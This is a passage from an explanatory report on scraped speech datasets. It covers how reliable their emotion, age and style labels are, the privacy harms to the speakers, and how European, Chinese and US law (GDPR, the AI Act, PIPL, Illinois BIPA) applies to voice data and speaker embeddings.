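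VoiceNet's raters had a much harder task. Three psychology experts listened to each clip and rated whether a named emotion, one of 40, was absent, weakly present or strongly present. Schuhmann and colleagues reduced the answers to yes or no and found a kappa of 0.086. If the experts said yes about half the time, all three agreed on roughly 31 per cent of the items, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

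Kappa can be low even when raters give similar scores. In the Urdu corpus *UrduSpeech* (2026), nearly 93 per cent of quality scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, and about 88 per cent of the scores were within one point of each other. Kappa was only 0.141 because chance agreement is high when almost everyone gives high marks. This can't explain the VoiceNet result, since the team had chosen the items so that yes and no would both be common.

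The result for talking style was worse. Eight raters judged whether a clip showed an attribute at a given level, usually on a seven-level scale. Four of them held psychology degrees and did 95 per cent of the work. On the 5,583 items with three ratings, kappa was −0.022. The team had decided in advance to call an attribute reliable if it had at least 20 such items, a kappa above 0.20 and a confidence interval entirely above zero. None of the 57 attributes met these criteria, and the highest kappa was 0.085, for vocal stance.

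Those 57 attributes include gender presentation and age range. Listeners had to decide whether a voice matched one particular step on a scale, so the results don't show that they cannot tell a man from a woman. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute the results to the definitions of the levels and the difficulty of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also chose the clips, half of which were supposed to match the given level. A majority of raters said yes to only 28 per cent of the clips, so they accepted at most about 57 per cent of Gemini's matches.

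Emolia's emotion scores carry more information than the low kappa might suggest. When the classifier behind them predicted that an emotion was present, a majority of the experts agreed 79 per cent of the time. However, a majority also heard 35 to 38 per cent of the emotions that the classifier had ranked lowest or that were opposites of its prediction. The scores are therefore useful for choosing a varied selection from millions of clips, but they are poor evidence about any single clip. For the style attributes in Emolia-Balanced, Schuhmann and colleagues report that a human rater matched the software about as often as two raters matched each other. This is weak evidence that the software is accurate when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

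Raters agree more on MSP-Podcast than on VoiceNet, but agreement is still low. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives a kappa of 0.23 for an earlier release of MSP-Podcast, compared with 0.48 for IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations. According to *EMO-SUPERB*, raters choose a main emotion from nine options. They reached no agreed answer for 19.4 per cent of the clips. Zhang and colleagues leave such clips out of their benchmark, as researchers often do, so published accuracy figures may apply only to the clips that people found easier to label.

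EM2LDL takes disagreement as its starting point. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *EM2LDL*, collected 3,998 short clips, about four hours in all, from Douyin, the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu and the video sites Youku and iQIYI. The speakers switch between English, Mandarin and Cantonese within a sentence. Twenty raters ticked every emotion they heard from a list of 32, and the label for a clip is the share of all ticks that each emotion received:

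share of emotion *c* = (ticks for *c*) / (ticks for all 32 emotions)

Clips had an average of 9.25 emotion labels each, and none had fewer than four. Serenity is a label on 3,962 of the 3,998 clips, and terror on 490. The raters were all between 19 and 25, so the labels reflect how young listeners hear these voices.

Li and colleagues report no kappa, so nobody can directly compare agreement among their raters with agreement among MSP-Podcast's. EM2LDL keeps minority opinions in its labels, whereas the single agreed emotion for each MSP-Podcast clip leaves them out. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (2025) nevertheless describes varied opinions as an advantage that helps to capture the complexity of human emotion. Users can keep that variety by working from the individual ratings.

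| Dataset | What raters decided | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese speech | Angry, calm or panicked | 0.857 |
| IEMOCAP | Emotion in an acted conversation | 0.48 |
| MSP-Podcast (earlier release) | One of nine options | 0.23 |
| VoiceNet, emotions | Whether a named emotion is present | 0.086 |
| VoiceNet, talking style | Whether an attribute is at a given level | −0.022 |
| EM2LDL | Any of 32 emotions | Not reported |

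The raters had different tasks, so the order of the agreement scores matters more than the exact gaps between them. Raters agree well when the emotions are few and distinct, and poorly when they have to make fine distinctions in ordinary speech. *SmoothConv and DuplexConv* reports that 82.4 per cent of a sample of its automatic labels passed a human check. That is an easier test than independent rating, because someone who has to accept or reject a proposed label will tend to accept anything plausible.

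### Harm from wrong labels

Emotion labels matter to the speaker even though they are unreliable, because they are attached to a recording of a real person and distributed with it. Suppose a woman whose speech is slurred after a stroke gets a high score for intoxication. Everyone who downloads the dataset gets that score, it goes into whatever they build from the data, and she has no way of knowing that it exists. Emilia2's makers plan to give each item a stable identifier so that corrections and removals carry over to later versions, which would help a speaker who found a mistake.

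Combining labels from many clips of one speaker can also make a weak label much more accurate. If a yes-or-no label is right 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority label across 101 linked clips would be right about 98 per cent of the time. In practice the errors are not independent. A man whose voice naturally sounds flat may get a high score for sadness in nearly every clip, so averaging would make the mistake look like a reliable result. Software that links a speaker's clips therefore increases the risk from both accurate and inaccurate labels.

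Several of LAION's categories, such as intoxication, sexual lust, shame and malevolence, carry a stigma, and Schuhmann and colleagues say that ethical barriers have kept researchers from collecting data on such emotions. Scoring speech found online with a classifier avoids those barriers, since nobody has to put a volunteer into such a state or ask about it. Emilia's filters do not remove children, so some children's clips almost certainly have a score for sexual lust. LAION could drop the sexual lust scores with little loss to research, because that category is among those that models detect worst.

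### Harm from accurate labels

Better classifiers would not solve the problem, because an accurate label can reveal something the speaker has chosen not to mention, such as an illness or where they grew up. Marmor and colleagues' software picked out 78 per cent of the legislators born in the former Soviet Union, probably by their accents. A legislator's birthplace is public knowledge, but an anonymous streamer may prefer to keep theirs private. Labels like these can also narrow a search for the speaker's name.

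EM2LDL shows how much information a dataset can hold about one person. Li and colleagues sorted its 231 speakers by gender and age group, and the dataset also includes self-reported personality types for 112 of them. One speaker contributed 864 clips. Twenty strangers judged the emotion in each one, which amounts to an emotional profile of that person, even though the purpose was to train software.

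Emotion labels can also affect people outside the dataset, because companies can use software trained on the labels to monitor them. Li and colleagues mention mental health monitoring as an application, and Zhang and colleagues mention call centres. A call centre operator whose voice a classifier labels irritable could suffer for it at work, whether or not the label is correct. EU law already restricts emotion recognition in workplaces. Speakers in Emolia might reasonably object to helping build such software, but the harm to them is moral rather than practical.

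Trait labels also make it easier to choose a voice to clone. Watanabe, Takamichi and colleagues (2024), in *Building speech corpus with diverse voice characteristics for its prompt-based representation*, gathered Japanese speech from online videos whose viewers had commented on the voices. Paid workers then wrote descriptions, such as a middle-aged man speaking in a clear and polite tone. The team trained a model that finds a recording matching a typed description. LAION's public browser for Emolia-Balanced similarly lets users look for clips by emotion and style.

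Someone could use such a tool to find a frail, trustworthy-sounding voice and copy it from a few seconds of audio. This may not make fraud much worse, since software can also generate an elderly voice from a description. The speaker is most affected, because the labels might lead someone to use their voice in an advertisement or a scam.

There is no documented case of these labels harming a speaker. The papers on Emilia2, VoiceNet and EM2LDL report none, and none of them describes looking for one. The closest evidence concerns automatic gender recognition in general, which, according to *Voice or Stereotype?*, has a documented history of harming transgender and non-binary people. The case against labels in speech datasets therefore rests on what the labels make possible. It would be stronger with evidence that, for instance, an employer or advertiser had acted on them.

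### Finding and removing children's speech

Emilia2 lists filters for sound quality, language, length, overlapping voices and synthetic speech, but none for age, so the child tag labels children's speech without removing it from the dataset.

Using the age tag to remove children's clips would help, but it would miss some of them. Suppose a dataset has a million clips, 20,000 of them from children under 13. The models that Stewart and colleagues tested misjudged children as over 13 in 15.5 to 42.5 per cent of answers about six-second clips of classroom speech. At those rates, between 3,100 and 8,500 of the 20,000 clips would remain. Even when the majority of three answers was used, 12 to 38 per cent of the children came out over 13.

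Stewart and colleagues got better results by combining two questions. When they counted a speaker as over 13 only if the model answered yes and also estimated an age of at least 13, the error rate fell below 3 per cent in ten of twelve tests. That would leave fewer than 600 clips. The test had no adult speakers, so it did not measure how many adults with high voices a dataset maker would lose. For a collection the size of Emilia, losing some of them would matter little.

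Teenagers are harder to find. The band from 13 to 17 is five years wide, less than the average error of age estimates on celebrity interviews, and older teenagers can sound like young adults. To exclude everyone under 18, a dataset maker would have to discard many young adults as well or select channels by hand.

Removing children's clips will probably make software trained on the dataset worse at understanding children. Recordings made with parents' permission are a better way to address this than unlabelled clips from family videos. The dataset maker no longer needs the tag after removing the clips. Publishing it with the remaining clips only helps someone who wants to find the children that the filter recognised.

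### Tags for training or statements about people

Dataset makers answer most of these objections by saying that the labels describe the sound of a voice, not the speaker. This is a good answer for speech synthesis. A user who asks for an elderly woman's voice wants one that listeners will hear as elderly, so a label for perceived age is more useful than the speaker's real age. A recording of a 50-year-old woman who sounds 70 would be a good training example for that request.

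Calling a label perceptual works less well when listeners don't hear the same thing, because the term implies a shared perception. Listeners usually agree on gender and often on anger. Raters did not agree on VoiceNet's talking-style attributes, so the values for those attributes in Emolia-Balanced may record only how one model responded to the clip.

Some labels describe more than how a voice sounds. To produce some of its voice descriptions, the Emilia2 team gave a language model the transcript and the age, gender and emotion tags, and told it to "briefly infer WHO the speaker is likely to be". The team wanted a general role and a plausible scene to guide a synthetic performance, and told the model not to retell what the person said. It also treats the more theatrical descriptions as invented. But a later user who finds a description of a weary schoolteacher beside a real recording could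 easily take it for a fact about the speaker.

The makers could prevent much of this confusion by choosing which labels to publish with each clip. Labels for speed, loudness and whispering are useful for training and reveal little about anyone. Perceived gender and broad age bands are also useful, but the makers could leave them blank when the classifier is unsure, as Emilia2 does for emotion. Exact age estimates are hard to defend. Emilia2 keeps both programs' estimates in its records, although the language model that writes the descriptions receives only the band.

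## Data protection and AI law in Europe and China

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, protects the people whom personal data is about. For example, a woman in Lyon might stream video games on her YouTube channel under her own name. A dataset maker might then download a stream and publish an eight-second clip of her voice with a transcript, a speaker embedding, an age band, a gender and forty emotion scores. Another clip from the same stream might include the voice of a friend who had joined her on a call. Copyright and platform terms do little for the friend, because she posted nothing, but both women can rely on the GDPR.

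### Whether the clip is personal data

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information about a person who is identified, or whom someone could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. The streamer's clip has a speaker number instead of a name, but people who know her voice will recognise it, and others can compare it with the stream, which is still on her channel. The clip is therefore personal data for almost anyone who holds it.

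The friend's clip is less clear-cut. In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on coded comments that an EU banking agency had sent to the consultancy Deloitte. The law firm Legance (2026) explains that Deloitte had no reasonable means of reversing the coding, so the same dataset could now be personal data for one holder and not for another. A user who downloads the friend's clip and cannot find out who she is could rely on that ruling. The dataset maker would struggle to do so, because it has the stream's address and a public release will also reach people who know her.

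The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. According to a summary by Iceland's regulator, *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026), data may still be personal if someone can single out a record, link it to other data or infer something about the individual. Attaching a speaker embedding to a clip therefore weakens any claim that the clip is anonymous, since these embeddings are mainly used to link recordings of the same voice.

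Trained models can contain personal data too. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB said that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting individuals' training data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. One of its examples of a model that isn't anonymous is a model tuned on a person's recordings to mimic that person. A general voice-cloning model such as F5-TTS is harder to classify, because it can imitate people whether or not they were in its training data.

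### Whether an embedding is biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A recording, like a photograph, doesn't normally qualify. Computing a speaker embedding from a recording does count as specific technical processing. Whether the embedding allows unique identification depends on the software and the amount of speech, but it very probably does for a streamer with hundreds of hours online.

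The GDPR's strictest rules prohibit processing special categories of data, such as data about health or religion, unless one of ten exceptions applies. They cover biometric data only if someone processes it to identify a person uniquely. LAION used its embeddings to sort voices into broad types, so it can argue that it had no such purpose.

Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance, a screen that estimates the age and gender of passers-by to choose an advertisement falls outside the prohibition if it creates no template of anyone's face. A system that recognises a returning shopper falls within it, even if the shop never learns her name. LAION's advice to group an unknown speaker's clips under a made-up identity looks much like the second case. The same embeddings could therefore be ordinary personal data when LAION uses them to balance its dataset, but special category data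 when a user follows that advice.

In *The GDPR & Speech Data*, Nautsch, Jasserand and colleagues think speech data is likely to be sensitive, because it reflects a speaker's biology and behaviour and software can infer so much from it. The European Data Protection Board has not gone that far. Its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants call voice data "inherently biometric" but apply the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data only when the purpose is identification or the data is sensitive for some other reason.

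### What the labels reveal

Age, gender and emotion are not special categories of data, but a label can still reveal special category data indirectly. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court held that publishing the names counted as processing special category data because readers could deduce the officials' sexual orientation from them. By the same reasoning, an accent label can reveal ethnic origin. A high score for intoxication might count as health data, and one for sexual lust comes close to information about someone's sex life.

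Dataset makers cannot avoid the prohibition on processing sensitive data by arguing that the scores are unreliable. In case C-252/21, a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority decided in July 2023, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. It added that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

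Taken literally, this could make nearly all speech sensitive. Marmor and colleagues' software picked out most of the Muslim legislators by voice, for example, so any recording might reveal the speaker's religion to somebody with the right program. Courts will probably not go that far, because the Lithuanian case concerned something an ordinary reader could work out from a published page. A label beside a clip is much more like that page than the sound alone is, so a dataset maker may create the legal problem by adding the label.

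The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give scrapers some leeway for sensitive data they collect by accident. The idea comes from a 2019 judgment on search engines, which made an operator responsible only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". To qualify, a scraper must resemble a search engine in relevant respects, must not be seeking the data, and must find it difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the data is there. It must also filter what it collects, delete sensitive items as soon as it finds them, and test its models against extraction. A podcast guest's passing mention of her diabetes might qualify, but emotion scores that a dataset maker deliberately computes for every clip do not.

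### Made public by the speaker, or only by an uploader

One of the ten exceptions covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the Court held that clicking a like or share button on a website makes information public in this sense only if the user has chosen, through settings and with full knowledge of the facts, to show it to an unlimited number of people. Our streamer meets that test for what she says on her own channel.

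Her friend probably does not. Nautsch and colleagues distinguish people who disclose something themselves from people whom others put in the public domain, and apply this distinction to online audio and video. The retired nurse on the podcast falls between the two, because she knew the host would broadcast the interview but did not control who could see it.

The Court added a further limit in October 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not allow Meta to process data about his orientation obtained elsewhere to target advertisements at him. Likewise, a streamer who tells her viewers that she has diabetes has published only that fact, not anything a classifier later infers about her health.

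### Consent, legitimate interests and research

Even if a clip contains nothing sensitive, the dataset maker needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds to use it. In the EDPB's view, consent will rarely be available, because a scraper has no relationship with the speakers and cannot reach them all. Putting data online is not consent to scraping, and neither is not having a robots.txt file. The owners of hand-picked channels could still give valid consent, but only for themselves.

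Private organisations usually rely on legitimate interests instead. This ground has a test with three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing speech synthesis, even for profit, can pass.
2. The processing must be necessary, so no equally effective and less intrusive method may exist. Training a synthesiser takes a great deal of speech, but it is much harder to show that a public release must include exact age estimates or embeddings.
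3. The speakers' interests and rights must not outweigh the maker's. This step takes account of how sensitive the data is, what could happen to people, what they could reasonably expect and what safeguards the maker has adopted. Children's interests weigh more heavily.

Whether people can reasonably expect their data to be scraped depends partly on the platform. Under the EDPB's comparison, they can expect it on a site that allows scraping and tells its users so, but not on one that blocks scraping technically and says that it does not allow AI development with their data. YouTube is closer to the second kind, given its ban on automated access and its default setting on AI training. An uploader who chose a Creative Commons licence may expect more reuse than a friend heard on a call in the video.

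One example in the EDPB's guidelines is very close to the datasets discussed here. In it, an organisation that collects numerous voice recordings from the web to develop and sell a voice generation tool, and takes no additional measures to protect the data or limit malicious reuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. A maker with good safeguards might be able to, but the Board does not say which safeguards would be enough for voices. Its general suggestions include publishing an updated list of scraped sites, letting people object before collection, and deleting or anonymising unnecessary data quickly. Emilia already publishes its sources, but its conditions of use do not mention identification or cloning, which looks like a serious gap given the Board's example.

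The guidelines are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October 2026. They cover private bodies that scrape or reuse data to train generative AI, but not organisations that only hold datasets for others or universities that are public bodies. The GDPR itself applies to all of these.

The French regulator, the CNIL, had already taken a similar position in June 2025. In its guidance, it accepts that scraping for AI can rest on legitimate interests, but expects developers to define precise criteria in advance, delete irrelevant data and avoid sites that refuse scraping through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA. Courts may be more lenient. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on its adult users' public posts, and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis for the training. However, Meta had told its users about the plan and given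 them a way to object, which makers of scraped speech datasets have usually not done.

The GDPR relaxes some rules for research, but research is not itself a legal basis for processing personal data. A private research institute can rely on legitimate interests, while a public university acting in its official role must normally rely on a public task laid down in law. If researchers adopt safeguards, such as using no more data than they need, they may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it for longer, and national law may allow them to process special categories of data. The definition of research is broad enough to include privately funded technical work. These exceptions help a laboratory that trains models on its own copy much more than one that publishes the clips openly, because open release is difficult to reconcile with using as little data as possible.

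### Telling speakers, and taking them out

An organisation that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month who it is, what it is doing with the data and where it found the data. An exception applies if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and the EDPB wants organisations to weigh the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. In one of its examples, a developer with 20 years of forum and social media posts, without names attached, can publish a notice instead. In another, a developer who takes two years of discussions among 5,000 people, including their names and email addresses, must write to each of them.

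Emilia resembles the first example and VoxAging the second, since a student could message all 293 of VoxAging's speakers in a week. If the GDPR applies to a dataset like VoxAging, its maker will have trouble claiming that contacting the speakers would take disproportionate effort.

A public notice should give the sources as precisely as possible. The EDPB recommends listing domain names and web addresses in a searchable form, with the dates of collection. Someone who reuses a scraped dataset should also tell people how to contact whoever collected it. If a speech dataset was built in several stages, a speaker could use these contact details to trace it from the latest version back to the first.

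The streamer can object to processing based on legitimate interests or a public task, on grounds relating to her situation. The maker must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. She can also ask for erasure. Researchers may refuse if deletion would seriously impair their work, but removing one woman's clips from a collection of tens of millions can hardly do that. The maker need not work out for itself which clips are hers, but it can find them if she supplies the address of her video. It must also tell recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or disproportionate, and gated access makes it practical to do so.

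The EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete a speaker's data from a trained model today. It suggests output filters, with unlearning as a possible later remedy. *Regulating the Irreversible*, a commentary published by the *National Law Review* (2026), calls the EDPB's guidelines unusually candid about this difficulty and about the fact that scrapers may not know what they have collected.

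### Who is responsible for which copy

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. The EDPB treats a scraper and a developer who later trains on the scraper's dataset as separate controllers, each responsible in principle only for its own processing. If they planned the project together, they are jointly responsible. Amphion's team would therefore be responsible for collecting and releasing Emilia, and LAION for the embeddings and scores it added. A start-up that trains a voice model on the resulting dataset would need its own legal ground. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

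The role of a hosting site is less settled. Hugging Face could argue that it only stores files on its users' instructions. In December 2025, however, the Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, which runs a Romanian classified advertising site, after an unknown person posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that Russmedia was also a controller, partly because its terms let it use the advertisements for its own purposes, and that it must check advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. A dataset host with narrower terms might not count as a controller, but the ruling makes it riskier to host files openly described as containing sensitive labels.

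The GDPR applies to any organisation established in the EU, wherever the speakers live, so LAION, as a German association, has to comply even for a speaker in Brazil. It applies to a university in Shenzhen only in some circumstances, chiefly if the university monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Emilia includes German and French speech, and many of those speakers presumably live in the EU. But according to the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on territorial scope, collecting personal data online does not automatically count as monitoring; it depends on the purpose and any later profiling. Cutting speech into clips and transcribing it is probably not monitoring, but estimating each speaker's age and mood and linking clips over time looks much more like it.

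### Clearview AI as a precedent

No European regulator appears to have penalised the maker of a published speech dataset. The closest precedent is the case of Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the web and computed a numerical template for each face. Its customers, mostly police forces, submit a picture of a person and receive matching photographs with links to the source pages.

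Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They found that it had no legal ground for collecting people's photographs. The French regulator rejected legitimate interests as a ground because people who put photographs online do not expect a company to use them in a face search engine. Clearview argued that it had no office or customers in the EU, but the regulators replied that its service monitored people there, since the results could combine photographs of a person with information about them from the source pages.

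Two of these findings also apply to speech. Public availability was no defence, and the GDPR could apply to a company with no European office. But Clearview built its templates so that customers could identify strangers, which is the purpose that triggers the prohibition on biometric data. Emilia is meant for training speech synthesis software and has no templates or search function. Emolia falls between the two because its embeddings are public but not linked to names or pages. A company that loaded those embeddings into a voice search service would be in nearly the same position as Clearview.

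The case also shows that European data protection decisions can be hard to enforce abroad. France fined Clearview another €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying with the first decision. A European regulator would have little more power to collect a fine from a university in Shenzhen.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is revising these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have allowed organisations to treat data as non-personal if they themselves could not identify anyone from it. Another, Article 88c, would have stated in the GDPR that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI development.

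The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, has changed its position on the second amendment, the AI article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council's draft of 15 April 2026 rejected the article. The position it adopted on 21 October includes the article again, renumbered as Article 88bis. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council did not change its position on the first amendment and kept the existing definition of personal data, as the EDPB had urged.

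noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the campaign group that Schrems founded, claims that the new article would make processing "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads it differently: organisations would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights, because that is part of the ground the article refers to. The second reading fits the reference better, though noyb has a point that the safeguards listed in the article, such as the right to object, already exist. An express mention of AI in the law would also make it easier for developers to argue that their interests should prevail.

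KIberblick describes two other changes that would affect speech datasets. The first would allow special categories of data in AI training only if they are there incidentally, and developers would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. An earlier paper from the Council of the EU explains that the exception is meant for developers who did not initially intend to process sensitive data, so it would not cover labels added deliberately.

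The second change, Article 25a, concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code such as one of Emilia's speaker numbers replaces the name. Such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it, but would become personal again if the recipient passed it to somebody who can. Two laboratories sharing data privately could benefit from this, but a public release could not rely on it with confidence, because some people who download the clips will recognise a voice.

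None of this is law yet, so as of December 2026 dataset makers must still follow the existing GDPR. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides must negotiate. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments in the Parliament to the privacy parts of the package.

### The AI Act on emotions, age and gender

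The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems and models, so its rules on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation do not cover publishing a dataset of labelled voices in itself. They apply to the classifier that produces the labels and to products that companies train on the dataset.

Under the Act, an emotion recognition system infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data is wider than the GDPR's because the data does not have to allow identification. It therefore covers the sound of an unknown person's voice. The preamble lists emotions such as anger, shame, contempt and amusement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and the mere detection of a raised voice or a whisper. At least one of LAION's forty emotion scores, pain, is therefore not an emotion under the Act, and a tag for whispering is not emotion recognition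 unless someone uses it to infer a mood.

A biometric categorisation system uses biometric data to assign people to categories. The EU AI Act bans some of these systems based on a list of traits, which does not include age or gender.

| What software infers from a voice | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Banned, except for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets and some police uses |
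| Emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Emotions elsewhere | High-risk; people exposed to the system must normally be told |
| Age or gender | Not banned; people exposed to the system must normally be told |
| Whispering or a raised voice, with no inference about mood | Not emotion recognition |

The exception in the first row covers dataset makers who use software to tag voices by traits such as ethnicity so that they can balance a collection. It is limited to lawfully acquired datasets, so whether it applies depends partly on the GDPR.

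It is less certain whether age and gender classifiers could count as high-risk and so have to meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". The preamble ties this to the GDPR's special categories, which do not include age or gender. But both are protected characteristics in EU equality law, so a regulator could argue that the list covers them.

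The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025. According to the Commission's guidelines of that month, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not cover analysis of its customers. The duty to tell people that they are exposed to emotion recognition systems took effect on 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the Act's transparency rules began (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). A separate part of the Omnibus, in force since July, has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Once they apply, a company that sells an emotion recogniser will have to document where its training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. This would be awkward for a company that trained its system on YouTube videos made for entertainment.

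The Act also bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet. According to the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover other biometric data, such as voice samples. Somebody who built a search engine for voices would be subject to the GDPR but not to this ban.

### Chinese law

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, matters at least as much to this field because many dataset makers and platforms are Chinese. The law resembles the GDPR but has no legal ground equivalent to legitimate interests and no general exception for research. A dataset maker without consent will normally rely on Article 27, which allows anyone to process, within a reasonable scope, personal information that people have disclosed themselves or that others have disclosed lawfully. Article 27 no longer applies if the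 person expressly refuses, and the processor must obtain consent if the processing has a major effect on the person's rights.

Article 27 of China's Personal Information Protection Law is broader than the European exception for data made public, since it also covers data lawfully disclosed by someone else. A podcast guest's words would qualify, because she agreed to the broadcast. Speech from a flatmate picked up by the microphone might not, as it is doubtful that the streamer disclosed it lawfully. Article 27 allows processing only within a "reasonable scope", which the law does not define. Training a speech recogniser on published talk fits this limit more easily than releasing a permanent profile of the speaker's moods.

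Article 25 of China's Personal Information Protection Law forbids organisations to disclose the personal information they process without the person's separate consent, meaning consent to the disclosure specifically. A dataset maker can reasonably reply that the audio was already public. That argument does not cover new information, such as an age estimate or an emotion score, which nobody had disclosed before.

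China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric information as sensitive, along with health, religious belief, whereabouts and any information about children under 14. Processing it requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity, strict protection and, where consent is the ground, separate consent. The law does not define biometric information, but China's national standards on personal information list voiceprints as an example. Unlike the GDPR, the law covers biometric information even when it is not processed for identification, so embeddings released to balance a dataset are more likely to count as sensitive in China than in Europe. Lawyers can still dispute whether Article 27 removes the need for consent when sensitive information is already public. Even if it does, speakers who post recordings have not made embeddings of their voices public.

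For children under 14, the law requires a parent's or guardian's consent and special processing rules. Dataset makers' age labels do not match this cutoff. Emilia2 separates children from teenagers at 13, so deleting every clip in its youngest group would still leave clips of 13-year-olds whose voices the software did not classify as a child's.

Other Chinese rules apply more directly to scraping. Under regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, anyone whose automated tools unavoidably collect unnecessary personal information, or collect personal information without the legally required consent, must delete or anonymise it. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to use training data from lawful sources and to obtain consent for personal information where the law demands it. They exempt institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public in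 China. This exemption covers most university laboratories, but it no longer applies once a company turns their work into a product.

A Chinese team that puts clips on Hugging Face is arguably exporting personal information. Chinese law requires separate consent for this if consent is the legal basis and, above certain volumes, an official security assessment or a standard contract. Like the GDPR, the law can also apply to organisations abroad, such as a European laboratory that analyses the behaviour of people in China from their Bilibili videos.

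China's Civil Code of 2021 extends the rules on a person's likeness to their voice, which the GDPR does not do explicitly. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied this to a voice actress who had recorded audiobooks for a media company. The company owned the copyright in the recordings and passed them to a software firm, which used them to build and sell a synthetic voice. The court held that owning the recordings did not entitle the company to license an AI version of her voice, and ordered the two firms to pay her 250,000 yuan. Her claim depended on the fact that listeners could recognise her in the synthetic voice. This would be much harder to show for a speaker who contributed only a few of the millions of clips used to train a general model.

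## Voiceprint and publicity law in the United States

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so speakers there rely mostly on state law. Illinois offers the most protection. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers voiceprints and lets people sue without proving that they suffered a loss. An Illinois resident interviewed on a podcast may have a claim under the Act if a company took her voiceprint from the recording, though copyright gives her little protection.

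### What the Illinois Act covers

The Act regulates biometric identifiers and biometric information. A biometric identifier is a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Biometric information is anything based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual". The Act does not define a voiceprint, as MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* notes. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a note for employers from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, defines it as an analysis of pitch, tone, cadence and speech patterns that identifies or distinguishes a speaker, as opposed to a simple recording.

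A speaker embedding comes close to that description. Age and gender labels probably fall outside the Act, because it excludes demographic data and physical descriptions such as height and weight. It also excludes photographs, but not sound recordings. The Act does not mention emotion scores.

Before collecting a voiceprint, a private organisation must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. It must publish a policy for destroying the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the organisation, whichever comes first. It must store the data with reasonable care and may pass it on only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from it, even with consent.

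Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan of an employee's fingerprint was a separate violation, which the hamburger chain White Castle said could cost it more than $17 billion. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, but it left the two amounts unchanged.

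According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois certified a class of 1.2 million users of Amazon's Alexa assistant in November 2025, in a case about its voice recognition feature. Even with only one payment of $1,000 per person, they could claim $1.2 billion. A Cook County judge certified a similar class over Apple's Siri in January 2026, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026). Certification allows people to sue as a group and does not mean that the company broke the law. Both cases also concern a company's own users, whom it could easily have asked for a release, whereas a dataset maker has no such relationship with the nurse.

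### The voice-training lawsuits

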